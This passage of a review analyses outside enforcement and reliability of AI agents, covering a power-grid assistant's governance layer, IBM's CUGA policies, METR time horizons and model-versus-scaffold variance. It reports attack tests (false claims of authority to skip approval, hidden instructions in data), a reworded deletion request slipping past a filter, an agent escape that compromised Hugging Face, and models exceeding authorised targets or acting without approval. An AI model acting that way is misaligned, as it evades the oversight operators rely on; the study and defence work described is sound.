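Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, as email scanners and lists of blocked websites are. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to follow a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is not visible to the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to have it refuse to write emails at all.

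The essay is mainly about misuse and says that its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. It also excludes cases where people rely on flawed models for legal or medical advice, and says that studying the model makes sense there. The essay therefore only partly supports enforcing an airline's rules from outside the model, because a wrongly changed booking is usually an accident. But its point about context still applies, because a model can't determine whether a manager has approved a refund unless something outside it supplies that information.

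Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. The disagreement is fairly small, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for a few kinds of content that are harmful in any context, and don't consider such training useless in general.

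### Turning a duty into a rule that code can check

Doshi and colleagues adapt Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis to assistants. Their example is an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The assistant offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The assistant then emails the user's colleagues to explain the change and reveals the appointment. Nobody attacked the system and every tool worked, much as on the Mars lander.

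The method starts by listing the people the assistant affects and what each of them values, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for colleagues. Developers then work out what losses are possible, which behaviour could cause them, and what rules would prevent that behaviour. In this case they arrive at two rules:

- An email must not contain information that is private to people other than its recipient, unless the user has confirmed that it may.
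- After every change to an event, the assistant must send one email to each attendee.

Software outside the model would intercept each tool call and block it, require it, allow it or ask the user. The researchers checked the design with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were in place. The assistant could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules.

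The researchers had not yet built the software, so this result is about a formal model of it. The result also depends on correct labels. If a tool fails to mark the appointment's title as private, the check will not stop the leak. The researchers also limit their proposal to assistants with a narrow job, because it is hard to write precise safety rules for one that can do anything.

### An assistant for a power-grid control room

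The fullest test of outside enforcement comes from the electricity industry. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a prototype assistant for control-room operators. The assistant works with a digital twin, a computer model that uses real measurements to simulate the Greek transmission network.

The model can't run any tool itself. It returns a structured message that either requests a tool or gives a final answer. Software that the researchers call the governance layer then applies a series of controls:

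1. The tool must be one of nine on a whitelist.
2. The inputs must match a schema, which specifies what the tool accepts. A request with an impossible date fails at this point.
3. If the tool has side effects, the layer pauses and issues a single-use approval token. The operator has to confirm the action in the dashboard. The token is valid only for that user, session, tool and set of inputs, and it expires after five minutes.
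4. The assistant can take at most five steps per request.
5. The model receives results as numbered facts and has to cite them by number. The layer then inserts the value, unit and time. If the model writes a figure of its own, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead.

The researchers defined four invariants: only whitelisted tools run, no run exceeds its step limit, no side effect occurs without approval, and every number in the results comes from the grid software or the validated request. After each run, a test program checked these against the audit log, without relying on the model's account.

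Of the benchmark's 118 tasks, 62 are ordinary requests, such as finding the peak load on a given day or simulating power flows at a given hour. The other 56 test approvals, malformed requests, missing data, failed services and attacks. In one attack the user falsely claims authority to skip approval, and in another the grid data contain hidden instructions.

The main model was Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. It ran every task five times and succeeded 93.7% of the time, and all four invariants held in all 590 runs. Under attack, the model requested a tool outside the whitelist 15 times, and the layer blocked every request. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the model took nearly two seconds.

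### Removing the layer and replacing the model

Mylonas and colleagues then ran the tasks three times in each of three versions: the full system, the same model without the layer, and the layer with a simple rule-based router in place of the model.

| | Full system | Model without layer | Layer with router |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (354 runs) | 94.1% | 29.1% | 82.2% |
| Ordinary requests (186 runs) | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
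| All other tasks (168 runs) | 95.8% | 8.9% | 87.5% |
| Right tool on ordinary requests | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Runs with an unapproved side effect | 0 | 45 | 0 |

The overall comparison is biased against the model. Adding the layer to the model raised the score by 65 points, and adding the model to the layer raised it by only 12, but success on approvals, malformed requests, missing data and failed services required a structured response that only the layer could produce. These categories make up 126 of the 354 runs, so the version without the layer could not have scored above 64% however well the model performed.

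The 186 ordinary runs are a fairer test, and the layer still added 45 points on them. Without it, the model chose the right tool almost as often, but in 94 of its 98 failures it reported figures that the data did not support.

Part of this gain is better described as scaffolding than as governance. The full system condenses raw data into short summaries before the model sees them, which helps it do the task. The rule that blocks unsupported numbers enforces an invariant. The researchers switched these two functions off separately on 44 tasks that involve numbers, with 132 runs of each version:

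| | Task success | Answers with unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and number check | 90.2% | 0 |
| Number check only | 85.6% | 0 |
| Summaries only | 90.9% | 1 |
| Neither | 80.3% | 9 |

With summaries on, the number check reduced task success by one run because it withheld a correct answer that broke the citation rule, but no unsupported number reached the operator. With both functions off, the assistant gave unsupported figures in 9 of 132 runs, compared with 94 of 186 without any layer. Removing the other parts of the layer, including the numbered facts, must account for the difference, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

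The router's score also shows that a program with a fixed vocabulary could handle more than three quarters of the benchmark's ordinary requests. The researchers generated the tasks from templates, so only 87 of the 118 requests have distinct wording, and all 12 multi-step tasks use the same two tools in sequence. The router failed those 12 because it was designed to take only one action. Real operators would phrase their requests less predictably, so the model would probably contribute more.

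### What the 45 unapproved actions mean

Once the layer was removed, all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it. This doesn't show that the model disobeyed a rule, because the paper mentions no written instruction to seek approval in that version. Testing the model with such an instruction but without the layer would have shown how much the layer adds to a rule in the prompt.

The actions were also fairly harmless. The three tools that required approval either simulate a line failure or start a new forecast, and none can switch off a real line.

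Turning off one control at a time shows more clearly what each does. Without the approval gate, all 45 actions again went ahead. Without schema checks, 18 of 36 malformed requests got through. Without the step limit, only 45 of 78 runs stayed within five steps, and one made 14 calls. Each time, the invariants that the other controls protected still held.

### How strong is a perfect record?

The researchers repeated the test with three larger models. Overall success was 94.1% for the 12-billion-parameter model, 89.8% for gpt-oss 20B, 92.4% for Qwen2.5 32B and 91.0% for Command-R 35B. The invariants held in all 1,416 runs. They also held when the researchers made the main model's output more random, although the model then chose the right tool less often.

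Success did not rise with size, but this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The researchers developed the prompt and message format with the 12B model, so the larger models had to use an interface designed around a smaller one.

A perfect record in testing is also weaker than a guarantee. If a rule holds with probability q on each run, the chance of n runs without a violation is q^n. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest compliance rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

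$$q = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 1,416 runs, q is 99.79%, so the tests alone can't rule out one violation in every 500 runs. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the tasks are alike. The design is stronger evidence, because the layer treats the model's output as data and never executes it as code, so every request has to pass the checks. This argument depends on the code being correct, which the researchers have not formally verified.

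*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses "guarantee" in a weaker sense, to mean a bound on the probability that a rule holds. The paper also argues that no single layer of enforcement is adequate for assistants, however well built.

### Correct numbers from the wrong source

The invariants do not ensure that an answer is right. In the main test, the model chose the wrong tool or inputs in 11 of 310 ordinary runs. In five of these it used a similar but wrong data series, such as solar forecasts when the operator had asked about wind. In others it used the wrong day or hour. Every number came from the grid software, so these errors broke no invariant.

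The layer prints the source and time next to each result, which gives the operator a chance to notice a problem. The study doesn't show whether operators would, because its test program played the operator and approved the model's proposals automatically. In three runs the model proposed a simulation with one line when the user had asked for two. A person might have caught this, but the study didn't test how well people do at such checks.

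### Policies that are really instructions

Companies often call both gates and instructions "governance". *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system for CUGA, an open-source assistant from IBM. The system can block a request before the model sees it, add instructions to the prompt, add notes to tool descriptions, pause for human approval, and reformat the final answer.

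The researchers tested it on 26 business tasks, most of them about recruitment data, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each version ran three times. Success rose from 46.2% with no policies to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. This looks like strong evidence that governance makes assistants better at their work, until one looks at the policies:

| Policy | What it tells the model |
|---|---|
| Capability limits | Which questions no tool can answer, so that it declines them |
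| Tool warnings | Which 19 tools are unreliable |
| Multiple sources | To call several specific tools instead of one summary tool |
| Averages | To divide the total by the number of vacancies when asked what is usual |
| Missing details | When to ask for a vacancy's ID and when to decline |

All five are text that the model reads and may ignore. The last four are scaffolding because they help the model get answers right. The first is closer to governance because it limits what the assistant should attempt. The paper's main text presents it as an "Intent Guard", the type of policy that blocks requests, but the appendix lists it as a playbook, which adds instructions to the prompt. The model can ignore those instructions, so the first is also scaffolding under the definition used here.

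The policies raised the number of successful runs from 36 to 61 out of 78. The policy on capability limits fixed five tasks, which account for 15 of the 25 extra successes. Without it, the model asked for irrelevant details or called unrelated tools when it should have declined. The gain may not carry over fully to new work, because the researchers appear to have written the policies in response to failures on these same 26 tasks. The policy on averages, for instance, corrects a single task, in which the model had reported a total of 2,913 candidates instead of the average of about 73 per vacancy.

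CUGA has an approval gate that scans the model's code for sensitive tools before it runs and pauses until a person approves. In a demonstration, an initial check blocked a request to delete every contact in a customer database. Shlomov and colleagues then simulated a reworded request that slipped past this check, and the approval gate stopped it. The initial check will sometimes miss such requests because it matches keywords and similar meanings, whereas the gate looks for the tool itself. The ablation did not measure either check.

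### Compliance in form only

A model given a written rule can also produce an answer that appears to comply but is useless. de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, studied this with invented banking cases. Llama 3.1 70B had to approve, approve with conditions, decline, escalate or defer each case. When it defers a case, a human reviewer needs to know what is missing and what would settle the matter. But it sometimes wrote only that the case needed further review because of its complexity.

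One version gave the model only a written policy, while the other added code that decided clear-cut cases before or after the model saw them. For example, the code deferred any case whose information was less than 15% complete. Further code rejected very short or repetitive arguments and controlled how the model generated and selected its options. On 300 cases, the share of empty deferrals fell from 27% to 7%, and decision accuracy rose from 42% to 91%.

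These figures overstate the improvement in several ways:

- The researchers gave every deferral written by code a perfect score. The model's own deferrals were still empty about 41% of the time in the enforced version.
- With only the written policy, the model deferred few cases, so the difference in empty deferrals was not statistically significant under normal conditions. It was significant when the researchers removed information from the cases.
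- Fixed rules supplied the correct decisions, using thresholds similar to those in the gates. This favours a system that applies such thresholds.

The gates decided only 33% of cases, so they can't explain the whole 49-point rise in accuracy. The researchers removed the other mechanisms one at a time but did not report how each removal affected accuracy.

The enforcement replaced some of the model's explanations with templates rather than teaching it to write better ones. This can still be an improvement, because a reviewer can act on a note that a case is 11% complete and needs to reach 15%. But an assistant can follow its rules closely and still do its job badly. When the researchers removed information, the enforced version got only 39% of decisions right, even though just 9% of its deferrals were empty.

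### When enforcement damages the answer

Enforcement can also make good answers worse. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, tested an outside layer that extracts a user's explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a number of items, and checks whether the answer meets them. If it doesn't, the layer prompts the model for a new version and specifies what failed. The test used 329 Chinese prompts and four small Qwen models.

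The layer improved compliance. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the number of answers that met every request the layer had identified rose from 209 to 284. Asking the model to try again without saying what was wrong brought no significant gain. The model's own reports were a poor substitute for a check. In one experiment, 18 of the 25 problems it reported fixing were still there.

But rewriting often damaged the content. In a sample of 60 answers that had triggered a repair, AI annotators judged 57 of the originals usable, but only 36 of the full rewrites. Changing just the faulty part left 45 usable. In separate samples, the least harmful method was to accept a repair only if it met every request and otherwise return the original. This spoiled 21–28% of the usable answers, compared with 52–78% for full rewrites.

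In two tests, the layer also treated 15% of sentences that only looked like requests as real requests, which could lead it to rewrite an answer that needed no correction.

Blocking a payment doesn't change the rest of the assistant's work, but a check that forces the model to produce something new gives it another chance to make mistakes. The Greek system avoids this by showing a standard summary when it rejects an answer. This works for grid data because software can produce the summary, but it would be harder for a letter or a report.

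### Wrong rules and weak barriers

Enforcement also depends on having the right rule. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a specification may be wrong and that blocking unsafe actions one at a time may still leave the whole task unsafe. For example, if a gate stops refunds above $500, an assistant can still pay out $600 in two refunds of $300. To prevent this, the gate has to track the total.

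Outside controls must also be strong enough to contain the model. Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, argue that as more capabilities move into the model, permissions and policy must be enforced as infrastructure. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which an AI lab's agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test environment was itself an outside control. The Greek study tested no model larger than 35 billion parameters and assumed that nobody could tamper with the governance layer, so its perfect record doesn't show that the same code would contain agents as capable as the ones that escaped.

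## Whether reliability keeps pace with capability

Operators depend largely on the model for the work that gates can't do, and models have improved greatly. People who expect better models to be more reliable cite the length of the tasks that models can now finish, while sceptics cite the inconsistent results when the same model attempts the same task several times.

### An early warning about larger models

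In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues compared models of different sizes from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models. Developers had also trained some of them to follow instructions. The larger and more heavily trained models got more questions right. But they also tended to give plausible wrong answers where early models had often avoided the question, and human checkers frequently missed the errors. At every level of difficulty, including the easiest, the models made mistakes and people could not be counted on to catch them.

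The paper's title overstates its findings. The models became more accurate, and their performance was more stable when the researchers reworded a question, although pockets of variation remained. But they got worse at handling questions they couldn't answer.

Later models state their confidence more accurately, and some decline to answer more often, as Claude Opus did between versions 4.6 and 4.8 in Li's test of obscure facts. But guessing is still common, even among the most knowledgeable models.

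### Fifteen models, five attempts per task

Rabanser and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the question so far, on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Rabanser and colleagues tested each model on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline half of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. The airline half of τ-bench has 50 tasks, but they used only 26 because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

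Every model attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with changes that shouldn't matter:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction.
- Tool calls failed at random, with a probability of 20%.
- The tools used different names, date formats and data layouts.

After each task, the model rated how confident it was that it had succeeded. For τ-bench, a language model also read the conversations and looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and attempts to get around the airline's policy.

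The paper's main conclusion is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The current version, from a 2026 conference, corrects the calculation of outcome consistency after readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint.

| What the researchers measured | Result in newer models |
|---|---|
| Calibration (stated confidence matches success rate) | Noticeably better |
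| Compliance with rules | Far fewer violations |
| Coping with failed tools and changed formats | Near the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Same outcome on every run | Still low, with little improvement |
| Higher confidence when right than when wrong | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |

Good calibration alone isn't enough for an operator to decide which cases to send to a person. That decision requires the ability in the last row, which has hardly improved on GAIA.

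The models also took similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order, and their token use varied widely. Costs were even less predictable on harder GAIA tasks.

The compliance results give the most support to the view that better models are more reliable. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, but serious violations were rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also supports this view. It reports that, when faced with a difficult or impossible task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test around a known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, so the result shows that a developer can correct a failure it has identified, but it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

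Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Princeton's *Key Findings*, the research group's own summary, suggests that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways of solving a task. The study did not test this explanation.

### What the consistency score rewards

The result on size depends on the consistency score, which is (2p − 1)² averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Because the score gives full marks for failing every time, a model can lose points by getting better. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task drops from 1 to 0. Consider two invented models on the same ten tasks:

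| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 3 | 6 |
| Tasks it solves half the time | 0 | 3 |
| Tasks it never solves | 7 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 75% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Chance that all five attempts succeed | 30% | 61% |

The larger model is less consistent by this measure, yet almost any operator would prefer it because it succeeds five times out of five on twice as many tasks. Pass^k doesn't reward consistent failure, because a model that always fails scores zero. So the finding that smaller models are often more consistent doesn't mean they are more dependable, since they may only be failing more tasks every time.

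The settings may also have favoured older models. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't offer this control, so they ran at their default settings, which could explain some of the variation in newer models. Reasoning models were still generally more reliable than the others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

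Five runs per task is also a small sample. A model with a 50% chance of succeeding on each task should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because some tasks will happen to go the same way every time. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task accounts for almost four percentage points.

Finally, each benchmark used only one scaffold, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that others could give "qualitatively different reliability profiles". For instance, a scaffold that checked for a missing answer file might make the same model look more consistent. The study therefore shows how 15 models behaved in two scaffolds, but not how much of the inconsistency comes from the models.

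The inconsistency is still real. For *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding assistants far more often on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They completed 52 runs of each combination of model and scaffold, then replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3. The larger model was clearly better on average, but by less than one standard deviation of the differences between identical runs. If a team had run each model once, the smaller one would have come out ahead 28% of the time.

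### Whether enough capability would make reliability follow

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and the group expects this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks every time and in how well they handle reworded requests.

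Simple arithmetic shows how far this reply goes. Suppose attempts at a given task are independent. For any average accuracy, the chance that five attempts all succeed is lowest when every task is equally hard, and highest when the model always gets the same tasks right:

| Average accuracy | Lowest chance that all five succeed | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% |
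| 99% | 95% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

An average accuracy of 60% is almost no guide to how consistent a model is, but an average of 99% leaves little room for inconsistency. The objection therefore holds for tasks that models have nearly mastered, and the reply holds for the rest.

The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing for an operator. Researchers replace a test once models can pass it, but an operator's task, such as applying an airline's rules on basic economy tickets, doesn't get harder every year. On a fixed task, accuracy can keep rising until little inconsistency is left. But operators tend to give better assistants harder work, and the inconsistency returns on that work. High accuracy on one set of requests also doesn't guarantee high accuracy when requests are worded differently, so operators still have to test robustness separately.

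### Whether mistakes become more random

Voting can remove mistakes that vary from run to run, but not ones that a model repeats every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured which kind dominates as models reason for longer and grow larger.

They usually drew at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

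Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and an incoherence of 1 means all its error comes from variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since models reason for longer on hard questions, the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning were much more incoherent, though about as accurate on average.

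Asking for more reasoning, by contrast, raised accuracy and, for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, slightly reduced incoherence. Long reasoning that a model produces without being asked may therefore indicate that the model is having difficulty, as it seemed to for DeepSeek R1 in the study by Gema and colleagues. Averaging several answers from o4-mini also reduced variance, in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but left bias unchanged.

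As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks had less systematic and random error, but systematic error fell faster, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

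Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so higher incoherence in larger models doesn't mean that they make more random errors in total. There is also a reason to expect this share to rise as a model improves. If a model passes a test with probability p, and error is measured as a squared difference, then bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so incoherence equals p. A model whose pass rate rises from 10% to 60% becomes six times as "incoherent", even though it fails less than half as often.

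The main results on multiple-choice questions use a different version of the formula, so the equation doesn't apply to them exactly, but Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with squared error. Larger models may look more incoherent on hard questions partly because they have started to get some of them right. Improved accuracy can't easily explain the link between incoherence and reasoning length, though, because models were less accurate on the questions that made them reason longest, which should have lowered the ratio.

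### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

The strongest evidence for the other side comes from METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the model should succeed four times in five.

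| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | 37 s | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |

The GPT-5 figures come from an earlier version of the test, and the others are METR's estimates as of February 2026. In the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 220-fold, doubling every four and a half months. The 80% horizon grew about 100-fold, doubling every five months and a little more. Growth on this more demanding measure was somewhat slower but still substantial.

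The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may not really be widening. METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the 50% horizon were actually 5.3 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the ratio between them would be about 5, close to that of GPT-5. METR considers the trends in the two horizons "very similar".

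Other analysts have found further problems with comparing the horizons:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models. Tasks of 2 minutes were almost as hard for them as tasks of 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizon had only just left this easy stretch by February 2026, so its next tenfold increase may take longer.
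- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.
- A commenter in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noted that some models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4. METR's curve can't represent this, because it assumes that success falls steadily with length.

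The test has also become too easy. When METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks, only 31 were long, and METR had timed humans on just five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

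METR's update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trends come mostly from tasks that software can grade, and it is uncertain how far they extend to other work.

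### Why both findings can be true

An 80% horizon is an average over tasks, so it doesn't mean that the model succeeds on four out of five attempts at each one. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The gap between what a model can do and what it does every time is wider on longer tasks. Cotra reports that of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. An operator who needed success every time could therefore give it only about a fifth of these tasks.

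METR and Rabanser's group are therefore measuring different things. Models can now handle much longer tasks well, so their reliability on a task of fixed length has improved a great deal. But every model has a range of tasks at the edge of its ability that it completes on some runs and not on others. As models improve, this range moves to harder tasks without necessarily narrowing. A benchmark whose tasks fall inside the range will show little progress in consistency, even while models become dependable on easier work.

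### How well a constant risk of failure fits

To predict reliability at success rates that nobody has measured, researchers need a formula for how success falls with length. In Ord's constant-risk model, if T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

The horizon at any other success rate s follows directly:

$$T_s = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}$$

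This gives an 80% horizon of about a third of T₅₀, a 90% horizon of about a seventh, and a 99% horizon of one sixty-ninth.

The constant-risk model overestimates the 80% horizon for all three of METR's figures above. It predicts 44 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's 25 minutes, and 77 seconds for GPT-4, compared with 37 seconds. For Claude Opus 4.6 it predicts 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times METR's estimate. AI models fail more often on short tasks than a constant risk implies, given how well they do on long ones.

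This pattern could arise because the risk of failure falls during a task, which is Ord's later view, or because it differs between tasks, which is Zhao's. METR's result for GPT-5 supports Zhao's view. If every task of about two hours carried the same risk, six attempts would all succeed on only a few per cent of the tasks and all fail on another few per cent. GPT-5's six attempts all succeeded or all failed on about two thirds of them.

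The choice of formula matters most at high success rates. Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes when calculated from GPT-5's 50% horizon. A METR-style curve drawn through both of GPT-5's published horizons gives about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

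### What each side expects

People who expect better models to bring high reliability think it will follow a path similar to capability's, but later. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to show a trend like those at 50% and 80%. If the curve relating success rate to task length keeps its shape, the delay is fixed. Ord's formula puts the 99% horizon about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, which is two years if horizons double every four months, or three and a half if they double every seven. The curve that fits GPT-5 gives a delay of about eight doublings, or roughly three to five years.

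Forecasts of the 50% horizon have sometimes been too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered this forecast much too conservative, since Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay on the same data, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending.

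A prominent forecast of the 80% horizon was too high. One projection in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, put it at about four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August, which a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called strong evidence against the projection. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about an hour in February 2026.

Princeton researchers conclude that "scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem" and call for training and design that directly target consistency. The progress in calibration and compliance suggests that such efforts can work, although the researchers can't confirm that developers were targeting those qualities. In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues predicted that as models take on harder tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

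Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the METR trend greatly overstates what models can do in real work. In November, Naam compared an estimate of the leading 80% horizon, 26.7 hours on 1 September, with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam matched the estimates to the same models. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

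The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of benchmark scores, well beyond the 16 hours that METR's test could reliably measure in May. Part of the gap may also exist because some of the companies' tasks are impossible, which is one of the objections Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon would be very short even if it rarely failed at the possible tasks.

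## How much of the difference in results comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's only by running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Rabanser's group did not do this. Other teams did in 2026, but their conclusions conflict. One team found that scaffolds explain more of the results than models do. Another found that changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. Much of the conflict arises because the teams compared different things.

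### Four sources of variation

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues write the average score of model m in scaffold h on run r as

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

Here μ is the average over the whole experiment. The model effect α is how far a model's average across all scaffolds lies from μ, and the scaffold effect β is how far a scaffold's average across all models lies from μ. The interaction γ is positive when a model and a scaffold do better together than their separate averages predict. The residual ε is how far one run lies from the average for its model and scaffold.

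Squaring each term and adding up over all runs gives four sums: SS_M for the model, SS_H for the scaffold, SS_MH for the interaction and SS_E for run-to-run variation. If every model runs in every scaffold equally often, the four sums add up to the total variation, and each source's share is its sum divided by that total.

The binding constraint thesis compares scaffold variance (HV, one model across scaffolds) with model variance (MV, one scaffold across models). Both come from the same sums. Averaged over an experiment with N runs, they are

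$$HV = \frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{N}, \qquad MV = \frac{SS_M + SS_{MH}}{N}.$$

The interaction counts equally in both, so HV is larger than MV exactly when the scaffold effect is larger than the model effect.

### How the choice of systems changes the answer

Suppose a small model scores 40% in a bare scaffold and 80% in a full one, while a large model scores 85% and 90%. Making both changes adds 50 points. If a team changes the model first, the model adds 45 points and the scaffold 5, but if it changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 40 and the model 10. Both splits are correct, because the large model and the full scaffold fix many of the same failures, and so whichever change the team makes first accounts for most of the gain.

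Analysis of variance avoids this problem by averaging over both orders, which gives the model 27.5 points and the scaffold 22.5. But the resulting shares still depend on which systems are in the experiment:

| Invented scores (first scaffold, second scaffold) | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model 40 and 80, large model 85 and 90 | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Same models, but the first scaffold is also good: 76 and 80, 88 and 90 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
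| Two similar small models: 40 and 80, 42 and 79 | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |

The scaffold accounts for more of the difference in results when a scaffold is weak or the models are similar in strength, and the model accounts for more when the scaffolds are all good or the models are far apart in strength. Zhang and colleagues' test of the binding constraint thesis used three nearly equal models, so it resembles the last row.

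### Experiments and leaderboards

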